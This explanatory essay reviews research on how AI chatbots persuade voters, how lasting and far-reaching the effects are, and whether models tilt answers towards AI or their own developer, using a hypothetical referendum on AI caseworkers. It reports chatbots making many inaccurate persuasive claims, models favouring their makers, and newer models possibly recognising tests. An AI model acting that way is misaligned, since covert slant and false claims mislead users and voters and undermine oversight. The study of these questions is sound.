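A council that raises the threshold for a vote or delays it because of AI influence needs to know roughly how large that influence is. Researchers have now tested this influence on tens of thousands of people. Most of their experiments measure a persuasion effect, which is the average difference in stated opinion between people exposed to a message and a comparison group.

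### When a chatbot sets out to persuade

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement before and after chatting with a model that tried to persuade them, for about nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, they moved 9.4 percentage points towards the model's side under the average set of conditions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

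In this study, giving the models personal information so they could tailor their arguments added less than half a point on average, although many people fear this kind of persuasion. Training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, while ten times as much computing power would add an estimated 1.6 points. A small open model did about as well as an earlier version of GPT-4o once a second model chose the best of at least twelve draft replies at each turn. The firm selling AI agents to Ruth's council would therefore not need the newest model for its campaign chatbot.

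GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in the United States, so the benefit of conversation may depend on the model and its instructions.

Chatbots have a harder time persuading people about candidates than about policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, so they could compare the two groups. More than 5,800 people took part, and another 500 discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, according to *Political persuasion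 by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*. The American conversations lasted three rounds of messages, and the model was told to stay respectful and factual.

The effects were larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements, but still small in the United States. In *Nature*'s *Peer Review File*, a referee describes shifts of 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale in an earlier draft. Most Americans already had an opinion of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, but Ruth had none on AI caseworkers, so the larger effects found for policies are probably a better guide to her referendum.

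Newer models may be even more persuasive. In the 2026 comparison of seven models by Chen and colleagues, 19,145 people took part in two experiments, one on US immigration policy and one on the minimum wage. The comparison group mostly watched an unrelated video. In the immigration experiment, the chatbots raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5. In the minimum wage experiment, the chatbots had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. The advertisement figure is an adjusted estimate from an earlier study, because a technical fault left the advertisement blank in this one.

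In the second experiment, chatbots argued against what each participant already believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people 18.7 points, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the British study, because they measure how many more people took the chatbot's side rather than how far the average person moved along a scale. The researchers measured opinions immediately after the conversation, when the effect is likely to be largest.

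### AI against debaters and canvassers

Outperforming an advertisement is a fairly low standard, because an advertisement cannot answer questions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Their four experiments included 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who did not learn whether their partner was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

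| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion | How much further AI moved it |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

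The debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Before their second attempt, they spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement after coaching was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first four rows was more persuasive than the AI after the researchers accounted for chance.

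In the last experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. So the AI could change what people did as well as what they said, at least when little was at stake.

The rules may have favoured the AI. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply, and they were communicating with strangers by text. A caseworker who has helped a resident with his payments for years and talks to him in person might well be more persuasive than a debating champion typing to a stranger.

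### Why speed and quantity seem to matter

A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To test whether speed and length explained the AI's advantage, the researchers made some of the AI models wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about as much as a debater. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

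The AI's rhetoric, then, was no better than the humans' when it had to work at their pace. The restriction cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants also thought its arguments were weaker and said they had learned less. Their sense that it understood them fell only about half as much. In the first two experiments, the groups of humans or AI systems that made more claims persuaded more.

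Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Each claim may persuade a little. A longer list is also more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, as waiting times did to Omar. Or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case, without weighing the claims. Long, rapid replies could also leave people less time to think of objections.

The British study had similar results. Its models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to focus on facts and evidence. That instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Techniques that human campaigners favor, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.

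But it is not certain that facts are what persuade people. In the comparison of frontier models, the same instruction to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations with more named sources and numbers did not change more minds, but conversations that urged people to act, such as by calling a representative, did. These are correlations, and a chatbot may be more likely to urge action once somebody already agrees. Coaching also led the debaters to make 54% more factual claims without a clear gain in persuasion. And because the restricted AI had to be both slow and brief, we can't tell from the experiment whether speed or length mattered.

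Some of the facts that chatbots use to persuade people are wrong. In the British study, an AI fact-checker, which the researchers had tested against professionals, rated 81% of the chatbots' claims accurate. When the researchers told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. At the most persuasive settings, a typical conversation contained 22 claims, of which six or seven were inaccurate. The inaccuracy doesn't seem to explain the persuasion, since telling one model to invent facts made it no more convincing. It looks more like a by-product of making so many claims.

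Participants were poor at noticing false claims. In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up. Helen, who believed that every caseworker would get another job, would have been a typical participant. The persuasion effect therefore combines people like Omar, who changed their minds for good reasons, with people like Helen, and we can't tell from it how many there were of each. Accuracy may also vary with the side a chatbot takes. In the American election experiment, the models arguing for Trump made more false claims than those arguing for Harris, although all had instructions to be factual.

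### How long the change lasts

Four of the studies contacted people again.

| Study | Time since the conversation | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| British study of 707 issues | One month | About 10 points for GPT-4o | 36% to 42% of it |
| US presidential election | More than a month | 2 to 3 points | About a third of it |
| US immigration policy (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Five weeks | About 13 points | About 5 points |
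| AI against human experts | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |

The third row comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which used an older model than their 2026 comparison. The effect was the same whether the chatbot called itself an AI or claimed to be human, which suggests that labeling chatbots as AI may not make them less persuasive.

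Roughly a third of the change remains after a month. In the longest follow-up, most of what remained was gone within a year. The effect of human persuaders faded even more, from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months.

Ruth voted a week after her evening with the chatbot, sooner than any of these follow-ups. A campaign could also save its chatbot for the last few days before an election. The fading effect of a single conversation is weak evidence about people who ask a chatbot about politics every week. Their opinions might return to where they started between conversations, or the effects might add up.

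### When voters only want information

In all of these experiments, somebody had told the AI to persuade. Ruth's chatbot had no such instructions.

In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 31 models answer survey questions as if they were American voters. A model that looked moderate overall often combined strongly liberal answers on some subjects with strongly conservative answers on others. For each subject, the researchers then picked a model with extreme views.

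In the experiment, 1,500 Americans each answered four policy questions. For each question, each person was randomly assigned to answer with or without a chat box connected to the chosen model, which had no instructions to persuade. Those with a chat box had to spend at least three minutes on the question and sent about three messages. They asked for information in two thirds of the messages and for the chatbot's own position in only 3.5%.

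People who had used the chatbot were about 5 percentage points more likely to give the same answer as the model. The difference was 7 points on immigration and 8 on policing. People who followed politics closely moved as much as those who didn't, even though most research on persuasion finds that well-informed people are harder to move.

The result suggests that AI can influence political opinions even without a campaign behind it. But the effect of ordinary use may be smaller than 5 points, because the researchers chose models with extreme views and required people to spend three minutes with them. The comparison group also had nothing to read and typically answered within 16 seconds, so the study compares using a chatbot with doing no research at all. A voter without a chatbot might have consulted a newspaper or a search engine, which could have moved her opinion as far, in the same direction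 or another.

### Why points on a scale are not votes

Suppose ten residents rate the proposal for AI caseworkers from 0 to 100, and anyone above 50 will vote yes. A chatbot raises their average rating by 10 points. The number of votes this changes depends on where the residents started and how the increase is spread among them. If all ten move from 20 to 30, no vote changes. If all ten move from 45 to 55, every vote changes. If one goes from 0 to 100 and the other nine stay where they were, one vote changes.

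A referee for the *Nature* study made a similar point. Someone who lowers her rating of a candidate from 100 to 98 has changed her opinion very little, so the referee asked for a separate analysis of people who had crossed the midpoint of the scale.

Some studies report how many people switched sides. In the contest with human experts, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who had talked to humans. That is a large share, though some people may have switched without being persuaded. The frontier-model comparison and the study of voters seeking information also measure how many people take a side, rather than how far they move on a scale.

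People who switch sides in a survey may not vote that way. Participants answered minutes after hearing one side's case, with no reply from the other. In a real campaign, they would see more leaflets and have more conversations before voting, and some of those who changed their minds would not vote.

### The arithmetic of reach

The effect on a result also depends on how many voters use a chatbot and whether it moves them all the same way:

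change in the yes vote = share of voters who consult a chatbot × (share of them who switch to yes − share who switch to no)

| Voters who consult a chatbot | Of these, switch to yes | Of these, switch to no | Change in the yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0% | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 5 points |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 0 points |

The gap between the two sides changes by twice as much, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. In the last row, the switches cancel out. Averages over many issues, such as those in the British study, measure movement towards whichever side the chatbot argued for, so they can't show how far chatbots would shift any particular result.

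In Ruth's town, the caseworkers would have won by 10,200 votes to 9,800 without chatbots. Surveys suggest that at most about 7% of voters have let a chatbot help with a vote, or 1,400 people in her town. If the chatbots all favoured the agents and moved 5% of these users, as in the information study, 70 votes would change and the caseworkers would still win by 260. Reversing the result would require 201 people to switch. At the same rate, that would need about 4,000 users, or one voter in five. Changing 600 votes, as in the earlier example, would need 12,000 users, or three voters in five.

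Chatbots are therefore unlikely to decide many votes at present, unless the vote is very close or their effect is well above 5%. This could change quickly if more people start using them. But the 5% figure does not apply to people who just glance at an AI summary above their search results, which is much less exposure than a three-minute conversation.

### Whether people would pay attention outside a survey

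The most serious objection to the experiments is still that the researchers paid people for their attention, which a campaign would have to win. Participants in the three-country election study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This too differs from ordinary politics, but it could just as easily have made them more resistant as less.

Participants in the British study were free to leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average. They had already chosen to take a survey, though, and the researchers doubt that many voters would sit through a long political argument with a chatbot.

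In a 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues tried to measure how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot about politics. They paid for advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to do so. The first campaign cost about $200 and produced 55 conversations. In the second, they offered $1 to anyone who took part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that advertisement, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations. If each had the effect that the researchers had measured after five weeks, about 5 points, the campaign would gain 57,000 votes, spread across the country.

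They estimated that persuading one voter cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, depending on how a campaign finds people to talk to, and $100 with a YouTube video ad. They concluded that chatbots were not yet a much greater threat than existing campaign methods, mainly because it was hard to get enough people to use the chatbots.

However, Chen and colleagues' cost comparison assumes that an advertisement would keep only 1% of its survey effect in real life, while a chatbot would keep all of its effect. They took the 1% from the most pessimistic of twelve experts they consulted about advertisements. The experts' median estimate was 14%. If both methods kept 14%, persuading one voter would cost about $7 with an advertisement and $340 to $530 with a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, and they noticed that people who came through Meta engaged with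 it less than paid participants did. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that an AI may seem more neutral in a university study than in a political campaign.

The chatbot in this study was no more persuasive than an advertisement, but one built on a newer model would do better. Campaigns may also find cheaper ways to start a conversation. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, some reportedly use AI to text with voters, who then don't have to visit a website or click on anything.

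The objection is weaker for ordinary use. Nobody paid Ruth or sent her an advertisement. She started the conversation because she wanted to know how to vote, so she had a reason to read the answer. Millions of people already open general-purpose chatbots by choice, so these chatbots don't have to attract attention as the vendor's campaign chatbot does. It is still unclear whether a conversation that nobody designed to persuade would move these users by 5 points, by 1, or not at all compared with what they would otherwise have read.

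### What result would settle the dispute

The experiments described here gave people one conversation or a few, at a time the researchers chose. A better test would follow everyday use through a whole campaign. Several months before a referendum, researchers could recruit voters who already use chatbots and assign them at random to three groups. The first group would keep using their chatbots as usual. The second would use a version that gives the strongest arguments on each side whenever someone asks about the referendum. The third would agree not to use chatbots for politics and would look things up in other ways. Within a few days of the referendum, all three groups would report how they voted.

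Comparing the first and third groups would show what effect chatbots have relative to the sources they replace. Comparing the first and second would show how much of that effect comes from the way the chatbot answers, which its developer could change. A fourth group whose chatbot secretly favoured one side would be harder to justify, because the referendum would be real.

If chatbot users voted within 1 point of the other groups across several referendums, the sceptics would be right for now. Even if half of all voters used chatbots, the yes vote would change by no more than half a point. If half of voters used chatbots and those users voted 5 points further towards one side, the yes vote would change by 2.5 points and the gap between the sides by 5, which would decide many close contests.

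Such a study would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference in an evenly divided vote, and about 39,000 in each to detect a 1-point difference. Asking people beforehand how they expected to vote would reduce both numbers. A study of only a few thousand people that found no effect could rule out a large influence, but a small influence could still be enough to make the caseworkers lose a close vote.

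## Whether AI systems tilt opinion about AI itself

When a voter asks a chatbot about a new bridge, the company that made the chatbot usually gains nothing from either answer. But in Ruth's referendum, the company might sell the council its agents, and even if it doesn't, it would probably like other councils to see AI agents succeed. A resident who asked the vendor's sales manager for advice would allow for his commission, but few people think to allow for the company's interest when they ask its chatbot.

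A motive to tilt the public's decisions about AI does not show that AI systems do so. Researchers would have to establish that the systems' answers favour AI, that users adopt this slant, and that users then want different policies. Either of the first two could be true without the next. A chatbot might exaggerate the pay in AI jobs without persuading its users, and someone could come to like AI without wanting weaker laws.

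### Answers that favour AI

For *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus ran three experiments on 11 models. In the first, they asked the models for top-five lists of investments, subjects to study, careers and start-up ideas. None of the 100 questions mentioned AI, but 75% of the lists included it, usually in first place. This may have been good advice rather than bias, since nobody knows how often AI belongs on such a list. The questions also asked for the best or most promising options "right now", a wording that seems to make models mention AI more often.

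Salaries are easier to check, because US government records show what jobs pay. Trabelsi and colleagues matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 others in the same occupation, industry, state and year. On average, the models overestimated pay by 11% for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others. The researchers then swapped the job titles within matched pairs and changed nothing else. An AI title raised the predicted salary by about 10%, although the AI jobs in those pairs actually paid only 2.7% more.

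In the last experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials American college programmes had awarded. Relative to the true numbers, their estimates were 28% higher for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes, so a general bias towards technology can't fully explain the results. All 11 models favoured AI on both salaries and degrees, so Ruth would not have avoided the bias by switching chatbots.

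Still, inflating a salary is different from taking a position on a referendum. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) came closer to Ruth's question, which is whether to rely on a machine or a person. In mid-2024 the researchers asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on each of 27 tasks. Every model gave the human a higher average rating. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from each predictor, one of which had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and had them bet on one of the two. Most of the models bet on the algorithm too often, even when it had the worse record.

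Bo and colleagues repeated the work with newer models in January 2026 and got different results. On average, the newer models trusted humans and algorithms about equally, and they rated the algorithm higher more often than the 2024 models had. They also bet more accurately, with only a small remaining preference for the algorithm. The direction of the bias depends on the model and on how someone asks the question. In 2024, a chatbot might have told Ruth that people make better caseworkers, and the same model might have chosen the software when working as the council's purchasing agent.

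### Answers that favour the developer

A chatbot could also favour the company that made it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven AI companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked for comments in 25 ways. Other AI models scored how favourable each comment was, without being told which model had written it. Some companies have worse scandals than others, and some models are more favourable to every company, so the study adjusted for both when measuring how much a company's models favoured it. A score of 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means complete approval of the model's own company and complete disapproval of the rest.

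Models from xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no evidence of favouritism. On a five-point favourability scale, these scores amount to about 0.6 of a point for xAI and 0.14 for OpenAI, which is too little for anyone to detect from a single conversation.

One of the 25 prompts asked whether a story was a reason to regulate the company involved more. In one case, the story was that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data. A DeepSeek model answered that the accusation was no reason for more regulation, and added that OpenAI faced lawsuits for scraping copyrighted material. The answer is quite reasonable, though Finke and Casper picked it as an extreme example. A reader would have to see how the model treats similar accusations against other companies to suspect bias.

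In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for favouritism towards a model's developer in questions that weren't about the developer. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the user mentioned Anthropic rather than another company. In another test, a user with a job offer asks for research on how much interesting work matters. A well-known paper arguing that employees can reshape a dull job appeared in 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic.

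The paper exists, and citing it is sensible in either case, so a fact-check would not have revealed the slant. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in more than half of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but the other models almost never did. GPT models showed no tilt towards OpenAI on these questions, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.

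Neither team knows what causes the favouritism. A company might train it in deliberately, or it might come from training data that includes employees' writing. In Finke and Casper's study, among the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest models showed the least. The favouritism could be declining, or the newer models might be better at recognising a test.

These experiments make it plausible that AI systems slant their answers about AI, but they don't measure slant on questions of public policy, which is the kind that matters most for AI policy. Finke and Casper's prompts all began with a story about one company, and Betley and colleagues asked about investments and jobs. Neither study asked whether a government should require audits of every company's models or whether a town should keep its caseworkers.

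### How using AI changes people's views

In the largest experiment on users, run in July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024) asked 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts to do three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. Afterwards, the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. They were also 5 to 8 points more likely to expect AI to do good, and no more afraid of losing their jobs to it.

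This is direct evidence that using AI can change what people want governments to do about it. But ChatGPT was helping with office work and didn't argue against regulation. Participants probably just found it useful, as most of them rated it. Ruth might similarly become more favourable to AI caseworkers after a chatbot helped her with a spreadsheet. She would have learned something real about the technology, but little about how often an agent would wrongly refuse someone's benefits. If enough residents reacted like this, adopting AI would help create public approval for adopting it, as in a self-ratifying choice.

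The ChatGPT group also placed itself further to the left and gave more support to government-funded training. An industry that wants to avoid government involvement is unlikely to have planned this. In the abstract of their published article, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) emphasise support for policies such as training and do not mention limits on AI. The University of St.Gallen, where Haslberger works, cautions that workers may feel more threatened as companies use AI more widely.

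A smaller experiment from April 2023 found narrower effects. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) studied 220 people, some of whom had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. Those who did became less afraid of the chatbot and of familiar uses of AI, such as in medicine, but not of more speculative uses, and their hopes for AI did not rise. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Both experiments measured early impressions, which may not show how chatbots affect people who have now used them for three years.

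Favourable claims about AI can affect people's views on policy. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of their 2,142 American participants positive messages about AI's effect on the environment. The messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies for technology that uses AI. A chatbot that emphasised the same benefits might have a similar effect, but the researchers wrote these messages themselves.

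*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which Americans broadly supported regulating AI. Those who trusted AI companies or the technology were less inclined to support restrictions. If using a chatbot builds trust, it might weaken support for regulation. But people who already dislike regulation may find it easier to trust companies, which could also explain the correlation.

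No experiment here followed the whole process from a slanted answer about AI to a changed view of AI policy. In the British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots instructed to persuade changed opinions on hundreds of other policies, so it would be surprising if AI policy were an exception. But it is unknown how much an ordinary, slightly slanted answer changes opinions.

### What a rise in use and concern would show

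A captured regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Some fear that AI companies could similarly capture voters. If that were happening on a large scale, one might expect people to worry less about AI as they used it more.

So far, AI systems haven't tilted opinion about AI itself. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025, while the share who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life hardly moved, from 52% to 50%. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* described voters as increasingly worried that AI would raise energy costs and take jobs.

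If chatbot use and concern about AI both rose, chatbots could still have reduced concern, but by less than other causes raised it. Suppose 60% of adults use chatbots and 55% of adults are concerned about AI. If using a chatbot lowers the share of users who are concerned by 10 points, it lowers the national share by 6 points, so 61% of adults would have been concerned without chatbots. A poll would also find 55% if chatbots had no effect and other causes had raised concern only to that level.

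Falling concern about AI would be just as ambiguous, since people might worry less because the technology had worked well or because the government had passed good laws. Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve the problem, because people who like AI are more likely to use it. Following the same people before and after they start using AI would be better, although a new job, for example, might change both how much they use it and what they think of it.

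A measure of overall concern can also miss changes in what people worry about. Chatbots might shift the attention of Ruth's neighbours from the right of appeal to electricity bills without changing how worried they are. Concern is also different from support for regulation. In the British experiment, people who had used ChatGPT wanted fewer limits on AI but more help for workers.

### The industry's open campaign

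AI companies and their investors can influence policy without chatbots. They can lobby legislators directly, and they also spent heavily on the 2026 midterms. Most of the money went through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates.

The best known, Leading the Future, wants rapid development and lighter regulation. Its backers include investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Estimates of its funds differ. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in June that it had raised more than $75 million, while Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) put the figure at over $100 million. A later tally by Citation Needed found that the group and its affiliates had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.3 million.

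But the industry is divided. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by late June, groups on the safety side had spent nearly $28 million and groups favouring lighter regulation had spent $22 million. Guardrails Alliance, whose backers include union members and AI safety researchers, formed in June to oppose Leading the Future, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

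It is hard to tell what the spending achieved. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website reports that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries and only one had lost. But Public First Action's candidates had won 10 of their 11 races, and both groups may have chosen people who would have won anyway. In July, Axios judged that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. The spending had also made AI a more visible issue, which doesn't necessarily help an industry that wants little regulation.

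Opponents can at least answer a campaign advertisement. The disclosure rules have gaps, since Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, need not name its donors and presents its work as grassroots organising. But a slant in a chatbot's answer doesn't appear in any filing. It also reaches people who came for advice, whereas most people recognise an advertisement as an attempt to persuade them.

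AI companies disagree about regulation, so capture might not tilt all their chatbots the same way. If chatbots reflected their developers' political interests, Claude might argue for a law requiring audits, while a chatbot from a company that opposed the law might argue against it. A shared slant is more likely in Ruth's referendum, since all the companies could gain from selling agents to councils.

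Lobbying can also succeed without changing public opinion. If a legislature passed weak AI rules that most voters opposed, the likely explanation would be lobbying rather than the influence of the industry's chatbots on the public.

### The experiment that is missing

To test whether slanted answers change people's policy views, researchers could recruit people who are undecided about replacing caseworkers with AI agents and randomly assign them to four groups.

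| Group | What participants do |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | Read ordinary sources about the proposal |
| Unrelated use | Do office work with a chatbot, then read the same sources |
| Standard chatbot | Ask a chatbot about the proposal |
| Balanced chatbot | Ask the same chatbot, with instructions to give the strongest case on each side |

Comparing people who used no chatbot with those who used one for something unrelated would show whether using AI makes people more favourable to it, as it seemed to in 2023. Comparing the standard and balanced chatbots would show the effect of what the standard one emphasises or leaves out. Half of each group should consider a similar proposal that doesn't involve AI, such as giving the caseworkers' jobs to a private contractor. If the standard chatbot increased support for the contractor just as much, that would show it was promoting cheaper services rather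 than AI in particular.

The researchers should use models from several companies and have independent judges rate the slant of each answer. They could ask about national AI laws as well as about the caseworkers, and contact everyone again a month later. They could also measure what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI models tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real British petitions, and the conversations had a sizeable effect on signing. A petition about AI in public services would suit the proposed experiment well.

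A fifth group could use the standard chatbot with a notice that its developer sells AI agents. This could follow the experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), fielded in July, in which British participants all talked to the same chatbot and only the disclosure varied. The chatbot argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign, and disclosing its intent to persuade made it less persuasive. A notice about the developer's financial interest might work differently, because a company can have such an interest without trying to persuade anyone.

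There would be good evidence that AI systems tilt opinion about AI if the standard chatbot made people more favourable to the agents than the balanced one did, had no such effect on views of the contractor, and moved people further when its answers were more slanted. If the two chatbots had the same effect but people who had used a chatbot for unrelated work also became more favourable, the cause would be experience of using AI, and more balanced answers would not remove the effect. If none of the groups differed by more than a point or two, Ruth's chatbot would have no special influence on decisions about AI, even if its developer stood to gain from them.

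## Whether individual influences cancel out in a vote

A slight lean in Ruth's chatbot might not change the referendum, because mistakes among 20,000 people may cancel out. One resident may trust the agents too much while another overrates the caseworkers. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out when such mistakes cancel out. His result, now called Condorcet's jury theorem, concerns a vote between two options, one of which is right. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing the right option, and the voters are independent of each other, then a larger group is more likely to decide correctly than a smaller one, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty as it grows.

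If 1,001 voters are each right 55% of the time, which is little better than guessing, about 551 of them choose the right option on average. Chance seldom moves that total by more than about 30, and the majority is wrong only if the total falls by about 50 or more. The majority is therefore right about 99.9% of the time.

If votes are independent, learning that Ruth voted correctly doesn't change the odds that Omar did. A secret ballot can't guarantee this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that people who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence or ways of thinking. If the council's leaflet leaves out the right of appeal, everyone who relies on it may go wrong together. In a more realistic version of the theorem, which the entry describes, even an enormous electorate is only as reliable as its shared evidence.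 If that evidence misleads most people one time in ten, the majority errs one time in ten, however many people vote. Voters were therefore never fully independent, and the question is whether chatbots add to the mistakes voters share.

### How few followers can decide a result

Now suppose that 200 of the 1,001 voters copy whatever one AI system recommends, and that the system is right 60% of the time. When it is right, the majority is almost certain to be right too. When it is wrong, the other 801 voters would have to cast all 501 correct votes needed for a majority, but on average they cast about 441. The majority is therefore right only about 60% of the time, far less often than before, even though the 200 followers are each slightly more accurate.

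The share of followers needed for this is easy to work out for a large electorate. Let s be the share who copy the system and p the accuracy of everyone else. When the system is wrong, the only correct votes come from the others, and they make up (1 − s) × p of the total. The majority is still right if

(1 − s) × p > 1/2, which means s < 1 − 1/(2p).

Above that share, the followers decide the result, and the majority is right exactly as often as the system is.

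| Accuracy of the other voters | Share of followers that can decide the result |
|---|---|
| 51% | 2% |
| 55% | 9% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 29% |

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, gives a more general limit that also covers votes with several options, and credits Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann with finding the threshold. This limit depends on how far the right option leads its nearest rival. If 40% of independent voters would choose the best of three plans for the benefits office and 30% would choose each of the other two, the lead is ten points and the limit is again about 9%.

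Karge also calculates the correlation between any two voters from the share of followers. If the system is as accurate as the voters, the correlation is the square of the share, so 9% of followers produce a correlation of less than 0.01. Nobody could detect a correlation that small by comparing a few neighbours' votes, but it is enough to remove the theorem's guarantee.

These followers copy the system every time, as Pete did, but most people who consult a chatbot don't. In the experiment on voters who only wanted information, using a chatbot made people about 5 percentage points more likely to give its answer. If half the electorate used one system and 5% of those users adopted its answer, s would be 2.5%. That many followers could decide the result only if the other voters were right less than about 51.3% of the time.

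Shared influence can also improve a decision. If 1,001 independent voters are each right only 48% of the time, perhaps because the leaflet confused them, the majority is right about 10% of the time. By the same theorem, a larger electorate would do even worse. If 20% of these voters follow the same AI system, and it is right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. So the case against shared influence depends on voters being fairly good at judging the question on their own.

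### Advisers that make different mistakes

The number of AI advisers matters as much as the number of voters who follow them. Suppose 4,000 of the 20,000 voters in Ruth's town copy AI systems that are each right 60% of the time, while the other 16,000 judge independently and are each right 55% of the time.

| What the 4,000 follow | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| One system | 60% |
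| Two systems, 2,000 voters each, with independent mistakes | 84% |
| Three systems, about 1,333 voters each, with independent mistakes | 93% |
| Three systems that always make the same mistake | 60% |

With two systems, the town votes wrongly only if both are wrong, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Chatbots may have an advantage over older sources for the same reason. If 4,000 residents used to vote as the council's leaflet suggested and half of them now follow a chatbot, the vote becomes more reliable even if the chatbot is no more accurate than the leaflet. Competition between providers helps in the same way, but only if their systems are wrong on different questions.

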